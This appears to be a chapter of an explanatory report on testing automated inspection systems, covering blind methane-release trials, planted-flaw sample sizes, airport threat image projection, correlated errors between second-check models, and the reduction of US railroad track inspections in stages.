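Developers' own tests can look much better than blind tests. Orbio Earth reports that its model raised no false alarms on 22 scenes without a release, from 2022 and 2024 tests at the same site. In the 2025 blind test, the company flagged 23 of 42 Sentinel-2 scenes without a release. The model or its settings may have changed between the two evaluations, but only the blind test guaranteed that nobody could adjust them knowing the answers.

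Blank scenes matter most for systems that report more than their predecessors did. According to The Next Web's *Google and NASA JPL release an AI model that maps methane plumes*, Google and NASA JPL's model flags about 50% more plumes than human analysts do, using data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. Google also analyzed EMIT data in the 2025 test and detected five of seven releases, but none of its usable scenes was blank, so the test doesn't measure how often Google's method reports a plume that isn't there. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes testing an EMIT model on seven of the Stanford releases and on 25 landfills known for high emissions. Those sites are more useful for finding misses than false alarms.

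### Why 29 out of 29

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have long used planted cases to decide whether an inspection method is good enough. They make specimens with cracks of known size, mix in uncracked ones, and count what the inspector finds. The same test works for concrete, since a builder can cast a slab with hidden voids of known size.

For critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft, NASA requires evidence that an inspection detects at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted way to show this, using at least 29 specimens with flaws of that size.

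The number comes from a short calculation. If an inspection detects each flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of detecting all n is pⁿ. For an inspection that detects exactly 90%,

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

An inspection that detects 90% or fewer of such flaws has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29 planted ones. If it finds them all, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90%. This is the same reasoning as the rule of three, applied to planted flaws instead of cleared places. At the same confidence, showing 95% detection takes 59 flaws without a miss, and showing 99% takes 299.

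An inspection that misses even one of the 29 flaws fails the test. An inspection that detects exactly 90% of flaws has about a 20% chance of finding at least 28 of 29, so finding 28 doesn't show that the detection rate is above 90%. A tester who wants to allow one miss has to plan for 46 flaws from the start. An inspection that detects 95% of flaws will find all 29 only 23% of the time, so failing the test doesn't prove that an inspection's detection rate is below 90%.

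AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, warns against inspecting the same specimens again to enlarge the sample. Inspecting 29 cracks twice still gives a sample of only 29, because a crack that is hard to see the first time will probably be hard to see the second time. For the same reason, nine teams that analyze one image of one methane plume do not provide nine independent tests of the satellite.

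The uncracked specimens are essential too because, as Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who calls everything flawed would have a perfect detection rate. Prosser (2023) reviewed NASA's crack-detection trials from the 1970s and found that they included no blank specimens from which to estimate false alarms. AFGROW recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones when the inspector records only a yes or no. Carbon Mapper's test, in which it made 31 detections, also included five blank scenes. It classified all five correctly, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 45%.

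### Reporting detection by size

Carbon Mapper's detection of 31 out of 31 releases also doesn't show that it detects 90% of releases at any particular emission rate, because the releases varied in size. If most were large, the result would be weak evidence about how well it detects small ones.

Suppose an inspector finds 98% of 5-millimeter cracks and 30% of 1-millimeter cracks. On a test set with 90 large cracks and 10 small ones, the expected detection rate is about 91%. With 10 large cracks and 90 small ones, it is about 37%. The inspector's ability is the same in both tests, so neither rate is very informative without the mix of crack sizes.

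The satellite tests have the same problem. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection* reported that teams in an earlier test identified 71% of emissions. The figure was 53% in 2022, but the earlier releases went up to 7.2 tons an hour, almost five times the 2022 maximum, so the drop doesn't mean that satellites got worse.

Engineers therefore report the *probability of detection* (POD) as a function of flaw size. AFGROW defines POD(a) as the proportion of all cracks of size a that representative inspectors would detect in a defined setting. A tester can estimate the whole curve or check one size, as NASA's 29-flaw test does. According to AFGROW, many engineers, including those in the US Air Force, prefer the curve because it is more useful.

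Estimating the curve from yes-or-no results takes at least 60 cracks spread across the sizes of interest. Cracks that the inspector sometimes finds and sometimes misses provide most of the information. Adding dozens of huge cracks would raise the overall score but hardly improve the estimate of the curve. If the instrument records signal strength, 30 cracks may be enough, because the results then show whether each detection was faint or strong.

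An operator can use a curve to estimate what the system will miss in a particular place. Sherwin and colleagues did a simple version of this for oil and gas wells in New Mexico's Permian basin, using 2019 emissions. Satellites that caught every leak above 1 ton an hour would find 20% of the methane from those wells. A limit of 0.2 tons would raise that to 62%, and a limit of 0.03 tons would raise it to 83%. These percentages are maximums, since satellites don't watch every well all the time.

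### Planting an image instead of an object

Researchers can test everything from the satellite's sensor to the analyst's verdict by releasing real gas. Inserting an image of a known problem into the stream of ordinary images is cheaper, but it tests only the judgment.

Airports do this with *threat image projection*. While a security officer examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them, usually 1% to 4%. The officer presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it, so that the test doesn't hide a real weapon. Schwaninger and Wales note that the idea is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

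In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared security officers' responses to projected threat images with their results in covert tests at one European airport. The data included about 1.2 million responses to projected images over four years and 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did well on projected images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projected-image score.

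But officers found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected threats. A supervisor could therefore use projection scores to identify officers who need training, but should not expect an officer who scores 90% to find 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per officer were enough to rank officers roughly if the images were sufficiently difficult, but that decisions with consequences for an individual required more.

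Some of the projected threats were probably too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images from one airport. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, 34% of images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic 65% of the time when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% of the time when it had added the threat to a bag.

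Projected images also bypass the X-ray machine. If a faulty machine made real guns look faint, a stored image of a gun could still appear clearly. Buser and colleagues argue that projection can't replace covert tests, which can also check bag searches and pat-downs.

The same distinction applies to software. A hospital could insert old photographs of biopsy-proven melanomas into DERM's queue to see whether DERM flags them, but this wouldn't test whether clinic staff photograph the right mole. An insurer could mix photographs of roofs with known damage into the images its model reviews. To test the camera as well, it could loosen shingles on a house awaiting demolition and wait for the next imaging flight.

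Inserted images are a particularly weak test of software trained on them. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes researchers projecting threats into harmless cargo scans both to train and to test detection software. Google's methane model was trained on 3.6 million simulated plumes. If those plumes differ consistently from real ones, testing with more simulated plumes won't reveal the difference, but a metered release of real methane might.

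### Making planted cases harder

The methane tests took place in nearly ideal conditions, at a single stack in open desert, with known coordinates. In some of the 2022 images, a highway or a body of water produced a false signal about as strong as the real plume. An analyst who knew where the stack was could ignore the false signal. Maxar detected the smallest release, 0.03 tons an hour, but it also had an image taken on a holiday, when teams could assume no gas was flowing. Sherwin and colleagues say they can't conclude that anyone would find such a small leak in the field.

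They recommend future tests in cloudier places, and tests with several possible sources so that analysts have to work out where the gas is coming from. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in France of eight commercial systems, including satellites, drones and continuous monitors.

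Field data can also show when a test was too easy. The 2025 study covered 762 plumes that Tanager-1 had found in the Permian basin. Smaller leaks should be more common, but detections dropped somewhere below 200 to 400 kilograms an hour. The researchers took this as a sign that the satellite misses some leaks of that size, despite its perfect score in the test.

To test crack detection, testers often cut artificial notches, which may produce a different signal from natural cracks. Koshti and colleagues describe a *transfer function*, which relates the signal from one kind of flaw to the signal from another. A tester who measures both kinds on a few parts can then adjust notch results to apply to natural cracks.

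Airports can replace projected images that nearly everyone detects. Buser and colleagues suggest doing this when the average score approaches 90%. Scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better detection skills rather than familiarity with the images. Airports can also prepare complete images of bags with threats inside and check them for realism before using them, but this works only where officers can't see the actual bag.

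### When the operator knows about the test

Teams in the 2025 test knew the site and had good reason to expect gas, since about two-thirds of trials were releases. This can affect software as well as people. GHGSat's main method for outlining a plume started from the known location of the source. SRON, a Dutch space research institute, noted when it could see a faint signal at the site but would not have confidently reported it "in the wild". If every team did the same, testers could publish two detection rates, one with knowledge of the site and one without.

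A better remedy is to test covertly, as airports do. A regulator could release gas at an ordinary industrial site that a satellite company already monitors. Day, Levin and Zimmerle describe a release rig at Colorado State University that staff control remotely, which should make repeated releases easier. Their satellite partners know about the program, however, so a regulator would still have to keep the schedule secret.

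Surprise matters less if the tester can be sure that the operator uses the same software, settings and staff as on any other day. The tester should also decide in advance how to count cases that the operator declines to judge. In the 2025 test, teams could exclude a measurement for any reason, and the most common reason was clouds. The researchers published a second set of results that counted every undetected release against the team, and detection rates in that set were consistently lower.

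### Failures that nobody planted

An inspection that finds 29 of 29 fatigue cracks may still overlook corrosion, and a satellite that detects gas from a stack in the desert may miss a diffuse leak from a landfill. More test releases from the same stack would give a more precise estimate of how well the satellite detects gas from stacks, but no information about landfills.

Testers can widen the range by asking people who didn't build the system to design some of the cases, but the cases will still include only failures someone has thought of. Li and colleagues' method for unseen kinds of failure doesn't solve this, because planted cases don't represent ordinary use. A system therefore still needs random on-site samples, and each new kind of failure they uncover should become a planted case. For example, if a roofer on a random visit finds loose shingles that still lie flat, the insurer can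 add a photograph of that roof to its next test.

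## Using a second model or sensor as the check

Running a second model on a photograph an insurer already owns costs far less than sending someone to inspect the roof, so the insurer may buy a second roof-scoring model and send an inspector only when the two models disagree. Software engineers proposed something similar in 1978, called *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing every program several times mostly confined the idea to safety-critical systems. People have started experimenting with it again now that AI writes code cheaply.

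The second model is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

### How misses combine

Suppose models A and B each miss 10% of damaged roofs. If their misses are independent, B misses a tenth of the roofs that A missed, so both miss 1%. Otherwise the answer also depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both models miss exactly the same roofs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. With miss rates a and b, the share that both miss is

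ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)].

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 damaged roofs.

| Verdicts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Only A flags | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Only B flags | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Both clear | 10 | 55 | 100 |

Model B catches 90 of A's 100 misses if the two models' errors are independent, but only 45 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. That correlation also raises the models' agreement on these roofs from 82% to 91%, so an insurer that takes agreement as reassurance will be more reassured even though B catches half as many of A's misses.

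Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If each model misses one roof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same roof about once in a million roofs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 500 in a million.

Now suppose that 8% of damaged roofs look sound in the photograph, like the earlier roofs whose loose shingles lay flat. Adding more models that read the same photograph will not bring the joint miss rate below 8%, except by luck. If A and B each miss 10% of damaged roofs, each misses that 8% plus another 2% whose damage is visible. Even if their misses on visible damage are independent, both models miss 8.04% of damaged roofs, and the correlation between their misses is 0.78. This can happen even if the two models share no code, training data or supplier. A third such model would lower the joint miss rate only to 8.001%.

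### Programs that different people wrote

The classic test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

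Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Two programs, one from each university, failed together 325 times, although only about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.22. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation can make joint failures far more common than independence would predict.

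Some programmers made the same mistake in reasoning. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause the mistakes, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

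The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, though the most experienced real-time programmer's version also contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Proving that a particular set of programs does fail independently is also very hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires.

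### Shared errors in language models

Most large studies of shared errors between AI models use text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

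This measure doesn't translate directly to inspection, because two models that both miss a damaged roof necessarily give the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does. They compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

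For the damaged roofs at a correlation of 0.5, observed agreement is 91% and expected agreement is 82%, so the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

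If that trend continues, replacing both checkers with better ones will reduce each one's errors but leave a larger fraction of them in common. Both studies used models that are now old, but newer work also finds substantial overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

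n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Kohli's study used the majority view of 100 people as its reference standard, and those people were often divided. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where the reference was doubtful, although Kohli estimates that such cases explain only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

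A panel of models can still outperform its best member, but it doesn't always. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking e-commerce labels that outperformed every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one.

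Choosing a second model from a different developer seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, jointly accepting 8.9% of false statements against 8.4% for same-family pairs. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint misses by only 0.9 percentage points, and a slightly less accurate second model could cancel out that gain.

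### Shared errors in models that read images

There is less evidence on images, but it points mostly the same way. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about photographs. The average correlation in question-by-question accuracy was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families, and the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On the largest set of questions, weighted voting was right 86.7% of the time and the best single model 86.3%. In 2.5% of cases, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

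For chest X-rays rather than everyday photographs, *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found that error correlations between pairs of six models ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and averaged 0.46. The average probably overstates the correlation on a single task, because it combines three kinds of request. Nearly all the models made errors in over 96% of their answers when asked for a diagnosis, but in only 21% to 65% when asked a yes-or-no question. Mixing easy and hard requests makes any two models' errors look correlated. The wide range is still useful to a buyer because it suggests that some pairs complement each other much better than others.

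Wang and Li also combined the six models' answers by weighted voting, which cut invented findings by up to 85% but missed more real ones. Voting tends to discard findings that only one model detects, so it is the wrong way to use a second checker when misses are the main concern. The alternative, acting if *either* model flags a case, reduces misses but adds false alarms.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared the shared errors of two older models with those of two dermatologists, using 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results. The models were wrong on the same images more often than their error rates would predict, and the dermatologists shared errors to an even greater extent. For the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For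 the lightest skin, they failed together slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two models and two doctors are a small sample, but the result suggests that a second model may help least for patients with the darkest skin, who most need the check.

The same study followed commercial prediction services as vendors improved them. On one dataset, Amazon's update fixed 78 cases that Amazon, Baidu and Google had all got wrong, but introduced errors on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong. Amazon's accuracy improved, but the number of cases that all three got wrong did not fall.

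Models are much less likely to share some errors. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested whether medical image models changed their answers when a question was reworded. The average correlation between models was only 0.07, so a second model could expose many of these errors. But the study measured instability, and two models can both be stable and wrong. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. These cases were selected to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how common it is.

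A person reading the same image may be a better check on a model than on another person. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which used distorted images, one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than almost any model's mistakes did.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

A second checker also sometimes lets an operator estimate both checkers' accuracy without knowing the right answer for any case. Statisticians call this *latent-class analysis* because it treats the true state as a hidden category.

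Two tests on one group of cases do not provide enough data to estimate the tests' accuracy. There are five unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of cases that have the problem. The tests produce four counts (both flag, only A flags, only B flags, both clear), but the fourth follows from the other three and the total, so there are only three equations for five unknowns.

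Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a population in which the problem is more or less common. This adds one unknown and three equations, for a total of six of each. If p is the share of damaged roofs in a district, the equation for roofs that both models flag is

P(both flag) = p Se₁Se₂ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The other equations have the same form. They have two mirror-image solutions, and the analyst keeps the one in which the tests do better than chance.

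The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. It also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among damaged roofs, and separately among sound ones, knowing whether A flagged a roof gives no information about whether B did. Hui and Walter considered conditional independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

When applied to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a US school district and a sanatorium, the method estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. An earlier study had measured miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed disease, so the method did well even though the two tests were of the same kind.

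This method can also go badly wrong without any sign. Suppose two roof models each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 both among damaged roofs and among sound ones. The insurer runs both models on 1,000 roofs in each of two districts.

| Verdicts | District where 50% are damaged | District where 10% are damaged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 455 | 135 |
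| Only A flags | 45 | 45 |
| Only B flags | 45 | 45 |
| Both clear | 455 | 775 |

An analyst who assumes independence will conclude that each model has a sensitivity and specificity of 95.3%, and that 14.7% of roofs in the second district are damaged. These estimates are wrong, but they reproduce every count in the table exactly. Because there are six unknowns and six equations, the analyst has no data left over to detect the mistake.

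Each model therefore appears to miss 4.7% of damaged roofs instead of 10%. The error is much larger for the share of damaged roofs that both models miss, which is the figure the insurer cares about. Multiplying 4.7% by itself gives about 0.2%, when the true rate is 5.5%.

More data would narrow the margin of error without correcting the wrong answer. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test would need 50,000 samples to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. An insurer with two models could easily process 50,000 photographs and might mistake the narrow margin of error for accuracy.

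With more tests, analysts can include the correlation in the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people, with four of the tests correlated. Models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased results, while models that allowed for correlation lost little precision. They recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers aren't sure it exists. However, their models correctly assumed that the fifth test was independent of the others. Tests can also be independent in practice, and *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors among genetic tests.

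Adding an on-site inspector's findings as a third test doesn't help if the analyst still assumes that all three tests are independent. In the extreme case where the two models make exactly the same errors, the calculation will tend to treat their shared verdict as the truth and count the inspector as wrong whenever the inspector disagrees.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a more modest method that doesn't assume independence. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, each must have made an error. This gives a minimum for the number of shared errors but not a maximum, because a model that consistently gives the wrong answer never contradicts itself. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements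 that both models had accepted. An insurer could try asking which of two roofs is more worn, then asking again with the photographs swapped.

### What different second checks have in common with the system

Operators have several kinds of second check to choose from.

| Second check | What it shares with the system | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | The image, training and software | Errors that vary from run to run |
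| Another model on the same image | The image, and often training labels | One model's particular misreadings |
| A person reading the same image | The image | Visible problems that the model overlooks |
| Another sensor, such as radar | Location records, and often training labels | Problems that the original sensor can't register |
| A person on site | The address, and the verdict if someone reveals it | Problems that no remote sensor registers |

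Satellite radar and optical cameras, for example, fail for different reasons. An optical camera records reflected sunlight, so cloud blocks its view. Radar works at night because it sends out its own microwaves, which also pass through cloud. Its echo depends largely on the surface's structure and moisture. If a farmer mows a meadow during a cloudy fortnight, the optical satellite may miss it while radar picks up the change in the grass. Rain can make the radar signal harder to interpret by wetting the ground, but it has less effect on an optical image taken after the sky clears.

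The two satellites still share some problems. A narrow strip of grass may be too small for either one, and a wrong field boundary will cause errors in both. Keddie and colleagues point out that most tests detect severe disease more easily, which makes their results correlated. Similarly, a partly mown meadow may be hard for both sensors. An operator can't learn the size of this overlap from the studies of language and image models, and so has to measure it.

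A sensor doesn't need to be very accurate to be a useful check if its errors are independent of the first system's. Suppose the first system misses 10% of violations. If a second model also misses 10%, and the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5% of violations. An independent sensor could miss 55% of violations and leave the same 5.5% undetected, since 10% of 55% is 5.5%. If it missed only 30%, the joint miss rate would be 3%. The operator also has to count the sensor's false alarms, which may be numerous if the sensor is poor.

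Developers often feed radar and optical data into a single model. This can improve the verdict, but the model produces only one, so an operator can't see when the radar and optical data would support different verdicts. An operator who wants to use radar as a check should also keep a separate verdict based on radar alone.

### Measuring the overlap with a few visits

An insurer can measure the overlap by running both models on all its roofs, grouping the roofs by the two models' verdicts, and visiting a random sample from each group. Suppose it can pay for 1,000 visits and insures 10,000 roofs like those in the district where 10% are damaged.

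| Verdicts | Roofs | Visits | Damage found | Estimated damaged roofs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 1,350 | 100 | 63 | 850 |
| Only A flags | 450 | 100 | 10 | 45 |
| Only B flags | 450 | 100 | 10 | 45 |
| Both clear | 7,750 | 700 | 5 | 55 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 995 |

Each model missed about 100 of the 995 damaged roofs (10%), and both missed the same 55 (5.5%). If the misses were independent, we would expect both models to miss the same roof about 1% of the time. The correlation between their misses is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5.

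Most of the visits go to roofs that both models cleared, because that is where the joint misses are. Even so, the estimate depends on five damaged roofs. Finding five in 700 is consistent with about 18 to 129 joint misses and a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. These ranges may be narrow enough to reject a vendor's claim of independence, but not to choose between two similar products.

Testing the models on roofs already known to be damaged takes fewer cases, provided that neither model's verdict influenced which roofs someone inspected. If both models miss the same 11 of 200 such roofs, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8% to 9.6%. To show a joint miss rate below 1%, an insurer needs about 300 damaged roofs with no joint misses, by the rule of three. As with planted cases, the roofs have to represent the damage the insurer expects to see.

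The insurer should calculate the overlap separately for damaged and sound roofs, because two models can miss the same damage without raising the same false alarms. It should also do this for important subgroups with enough cases. In the skin study, a single average would have hidden the difference between dark and light skin.

### When a second automated check is worth its cost

A second model can make visits more productive even if its errors overlap with the first model's. In the example, model A cleared 8,200 roofs, of which 100 were damaged, so an inspector choosing among them at random would make 82 visits for each damaged roof found. Model B flagged 450 of those roofs, and 45 were damaged, so visiting only the flagged roofs reduces this to ten visits.

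Suppose a visit costs $150 and running model B costs $1 per roof. Finding the 45 damaged roofs costs $10,000 for the model and $67,500 for the visits, or about $1,700 per damaged roof, compared with about $12,300 using random visits. Model B is therefore worth buying if finding a damaged roof is worth more than $1,700 to the insurer. If only 1% of roofs were damaged, inspectors would need about 100 visits for each damaged roof that B caught, and the cost per damaged roof would rise to roughly $17,000.

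A second check is also more attractive when it is easy and safe to respond to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Similarly, an insurer can postpone a non-renewal notice, and a clinic can refer a patient to a dermatologist.

A third or fourth model reading the same photograph is much harder to justify. If 8% of damaged roofs look sound in the image and two models already miss only 8.04%, the insurer would do better to spend the money on another sensor or on visits.

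Some of the money that model B saves must also go toward random visits to the 7,750 roofs that both models cleared, 55 of which are damaged.

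## Reducing on-site inspection in stages

US freight railroads have long had to send inspectors along their busier main lines twice a week. Since spring 2026, some have sent them only once a week on part of their networks and relied on automated measurements to make up for the lost visit. They may do so only while those measurements stay within set limits, so the second visit should resume if the track gets worse, but only if someone notices.

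### What a geometry system measures

Track geometry is the position of the two rails relative to each other and to the line they should follow. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, lists the main measurements as gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in their height) and profile (how level they are). Lasers and motion sensors take these measurements from a special car, or from a boxcar or locomotive in an ordinary train. Software compares the measurements with the legal limits and reports each place outside those limits as an exception.

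A track geometry system can't directly detect bad drainage, overgrown vegetation, rotten crossties, cracked joint bars, or faults in switches and crossings. Railroads also use cameras, ground-penetrating radar and other instruments. But the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) that nobody had yet proved these to be as reliable as the required visual inspections, and that no combination of existing technologies could detect every defect covered by its safety rules.

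The railroads reply that most of these faults eventually move the rails. The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* argues that defects in ties, spikes and ballast (the crushed stone under the track) typically show up in the track geometry, and it leaves vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the castings where rails cross) to human inspectors. The argument is reasonable, but a geometry system can detect a fault only after the rails have moved. In one federal field test, inspectors found ballast washed away, apparently because a culvert had separated, where the geometry system had reported nothing.

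### Testing inspectors and machines on the same track

That test, in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), is useful because it treated neither method as the truth. At sites in Virginia and Texas, four federal inspectors rode along the track in a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels and pressed a button wherever they saw deterioration. A geometry system made four runs over the same track, and human editors reviewed its exceptions and discarded the ones they thought were false. An independent consultant surveyed the track before the runs and returned afterward to examine every flagged place and look for others.

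On average, the inspectors missed 57% of the deteriorated places and the edited geometry data missed 66%. The inspectors wrongly flagged 8% of sound places, compared with 0.7% for the geometry data. Overall, the two methods distinguished bad track from sound track about equally well. The inspectors did better on the broad group of conditions needing maintenance, and the geometry system did better on safety-critical conditions that involved geometry.

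These miss rates do not measure how today's systems perform on dangerous defects. The consultant's list included problems that only needed maintenance, the inspectors had to stay in the vehicle, and the geometry system was mounted on a light vehicle that may not have pressed loose track down as a loaded railcar would. On the other hand, the results omit any defect that the consultant also overlooked.

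The researchers found no sign that human review of the geometry data made detection more accurate, though they had expected a second look at the same evidence to help. The editors saw only the places where the software had already reported an exception, so they could remove false alarms but couldn't find exceptions the software had missed.

The researchers also pointed out that a high miss rate can be acceptable if inspections are frequent and the track deteriorates slowly. Suppose a defect that only a person can see appears on a line, and inspectors have a 57% chance of missing it on each visit, independently of the other visits.

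| Visits | Chance that it is still unnoticed after four weeks |
|---|---:|
| Two a week | 1% |
| One a week | 11% |
| Two a month | 32% |

The monthly geometry run doesn't change these figures because it can't detect this defect. It is also generous to assume that each visit has an independent chance of finding the defect, since one that is hard to spot on Monday will probably be hard to spot on Thursday. If so, more defects go unnoticed at every inspection frequency, and the second visit adds less than the table suggests.

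### The test programs

Starting in 2018, six large railroads ran federally approved programs in which they increased automated inspections and could reduce visual ones in phases. Each railroad had to meet safety targets before moving to the next phase. They had planned to finish in 12 to 18 months, but the programs took 18 to 32, and all had ended by late November 2022.

The programs produced less evidence about reduced visits than their number suggests. CSX never went below two visits a week during its 32 months, and the regulator later wrote that several railroads had not gone below the required frequency. According to *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill, BNSF and Norfolk Southern did cut visits to two a month. Norfolk Southern said some problems the machines can't detect had become less common because inspectors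 had more time to concentrate on them.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) told Congress that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on the test territories. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because such derailments are rare. If those territories would normally average one over the period, there was a 37% chance of seeing none if the risk had not changed, and a 14% chance if it had doubled. The result also excludes derailments from other causes, which are the ones most likely to be affected by fewer visits.

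The agency at first refused to go further. It told one railroad that cutting visual inspections "introduces a certain amount of risk" even though the test had succeeded, according to ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank. ITIF objected that no proposal for change could meet such a standard. A committee of railroads, unions and other interested parties failed to agree on a rule, and the agency closed the committee's task in March 2024.

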